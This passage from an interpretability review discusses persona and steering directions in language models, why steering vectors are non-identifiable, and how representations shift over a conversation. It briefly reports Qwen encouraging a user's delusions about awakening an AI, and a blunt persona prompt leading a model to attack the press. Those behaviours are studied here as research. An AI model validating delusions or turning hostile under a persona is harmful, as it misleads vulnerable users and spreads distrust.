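This evidence is partly circular. Researchers find most persona directions by giving a model persona prompts and recording what changes, so persona prompts naturally move the activations along those directions. This objection applies less to the preference vector, because Gilg and colleagues trained the Assistant's probe with no persona prompt before testing it under personas. A fairer test for traits would take the direction from one kind of material, such as novels, and apply it to system prompts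 about something else.

Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the network normally uses it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why with a short derivation. For small pushes, the change in the output is roughly α J v, where v is the direction, α is the strength of the push, and J describes how the output responds to each activation. If another direction u has no effect on the output, then J u = 0, so J(v + u) = J v and steering with v + u gives the same result as steering with v. The same holds for any multiple of u, so there are infinitely many equivalent directions.

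They also tried this on two small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, two extraction methods gave directions for positive and negative sentiment with a cosine of −0.54, so the two directions pointed largely opposite ways. Yet steering with either produced text with similar sentiment scores. This result is less convincing than the derivation, because two directions that both had little effect would look equivalent too. But Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular probes that tracked the same preferences, and they don't claim that their probe is the only one.

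The idea that overlap explains spillover has a problem if many directions produce the same bluntness, because the cosine between bluntness and distrust then depends on which of those directions a researcher happens to find. A prompt might also make a model blunt through a different mechanism than steering does.

The meaning of a direction can change during a conversation too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a user declared "opposite day" and the model gave a couple of reversed answers, false answers began to score as true. The researchers then found a direction that opposite day did not reverse, and replayed a conversation in which a model gradually came to claim it was conscious. Answers about basic science still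 scored as they had before, but the scores reversed for questions such as whether the model has experiences.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role that the conversation implies. A story that was clearly fiction had a much weaker effect. They also found that steering along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A researcher who measures "truth" or "bluntness" before and after a framing line may therefore be measuring two different things. Roles may mainly affect the statements relevant to them, which would fit the contrast between science and consciousness. This may also help explain why playing Darwin barely changed a model's representation of truth, while political personas changed it considerably.

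Even if measurements show that bluntness overlaps with contempt for experts, they don't explain why the two are linked. The timing suggests that such links come from ordinary text seen in pre-training. In OLMo-3, *Tracing Persona Vectors* found the first usable directions after 0.22 per cent of pre-training. The direction for malice reached nearly its full effect early, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end. Marks and colleagues similarly cite evidence that post-trained models reuse representations from pre-training. But none of these studies changed the training text to test whether the overlaps would change too.

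Researchers can more easily test whether an overlap causes spillover. Lu and colleagues developed a way to stop a model's activations from drifting beyond a set point on the Assistant Axis. Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about awakening an AI in one conversation, but it answered more cautiously when the conversation was replayed with this limit. A researcher could apply the same limit with the system prompt "You tell it like it is". If the model stayed blunt but stopped attacking the press, movement away from the Assistant would be a cause of the hostility. If the bluntness and the attacks both remained, the cause would have to lie elsewhere in the network.
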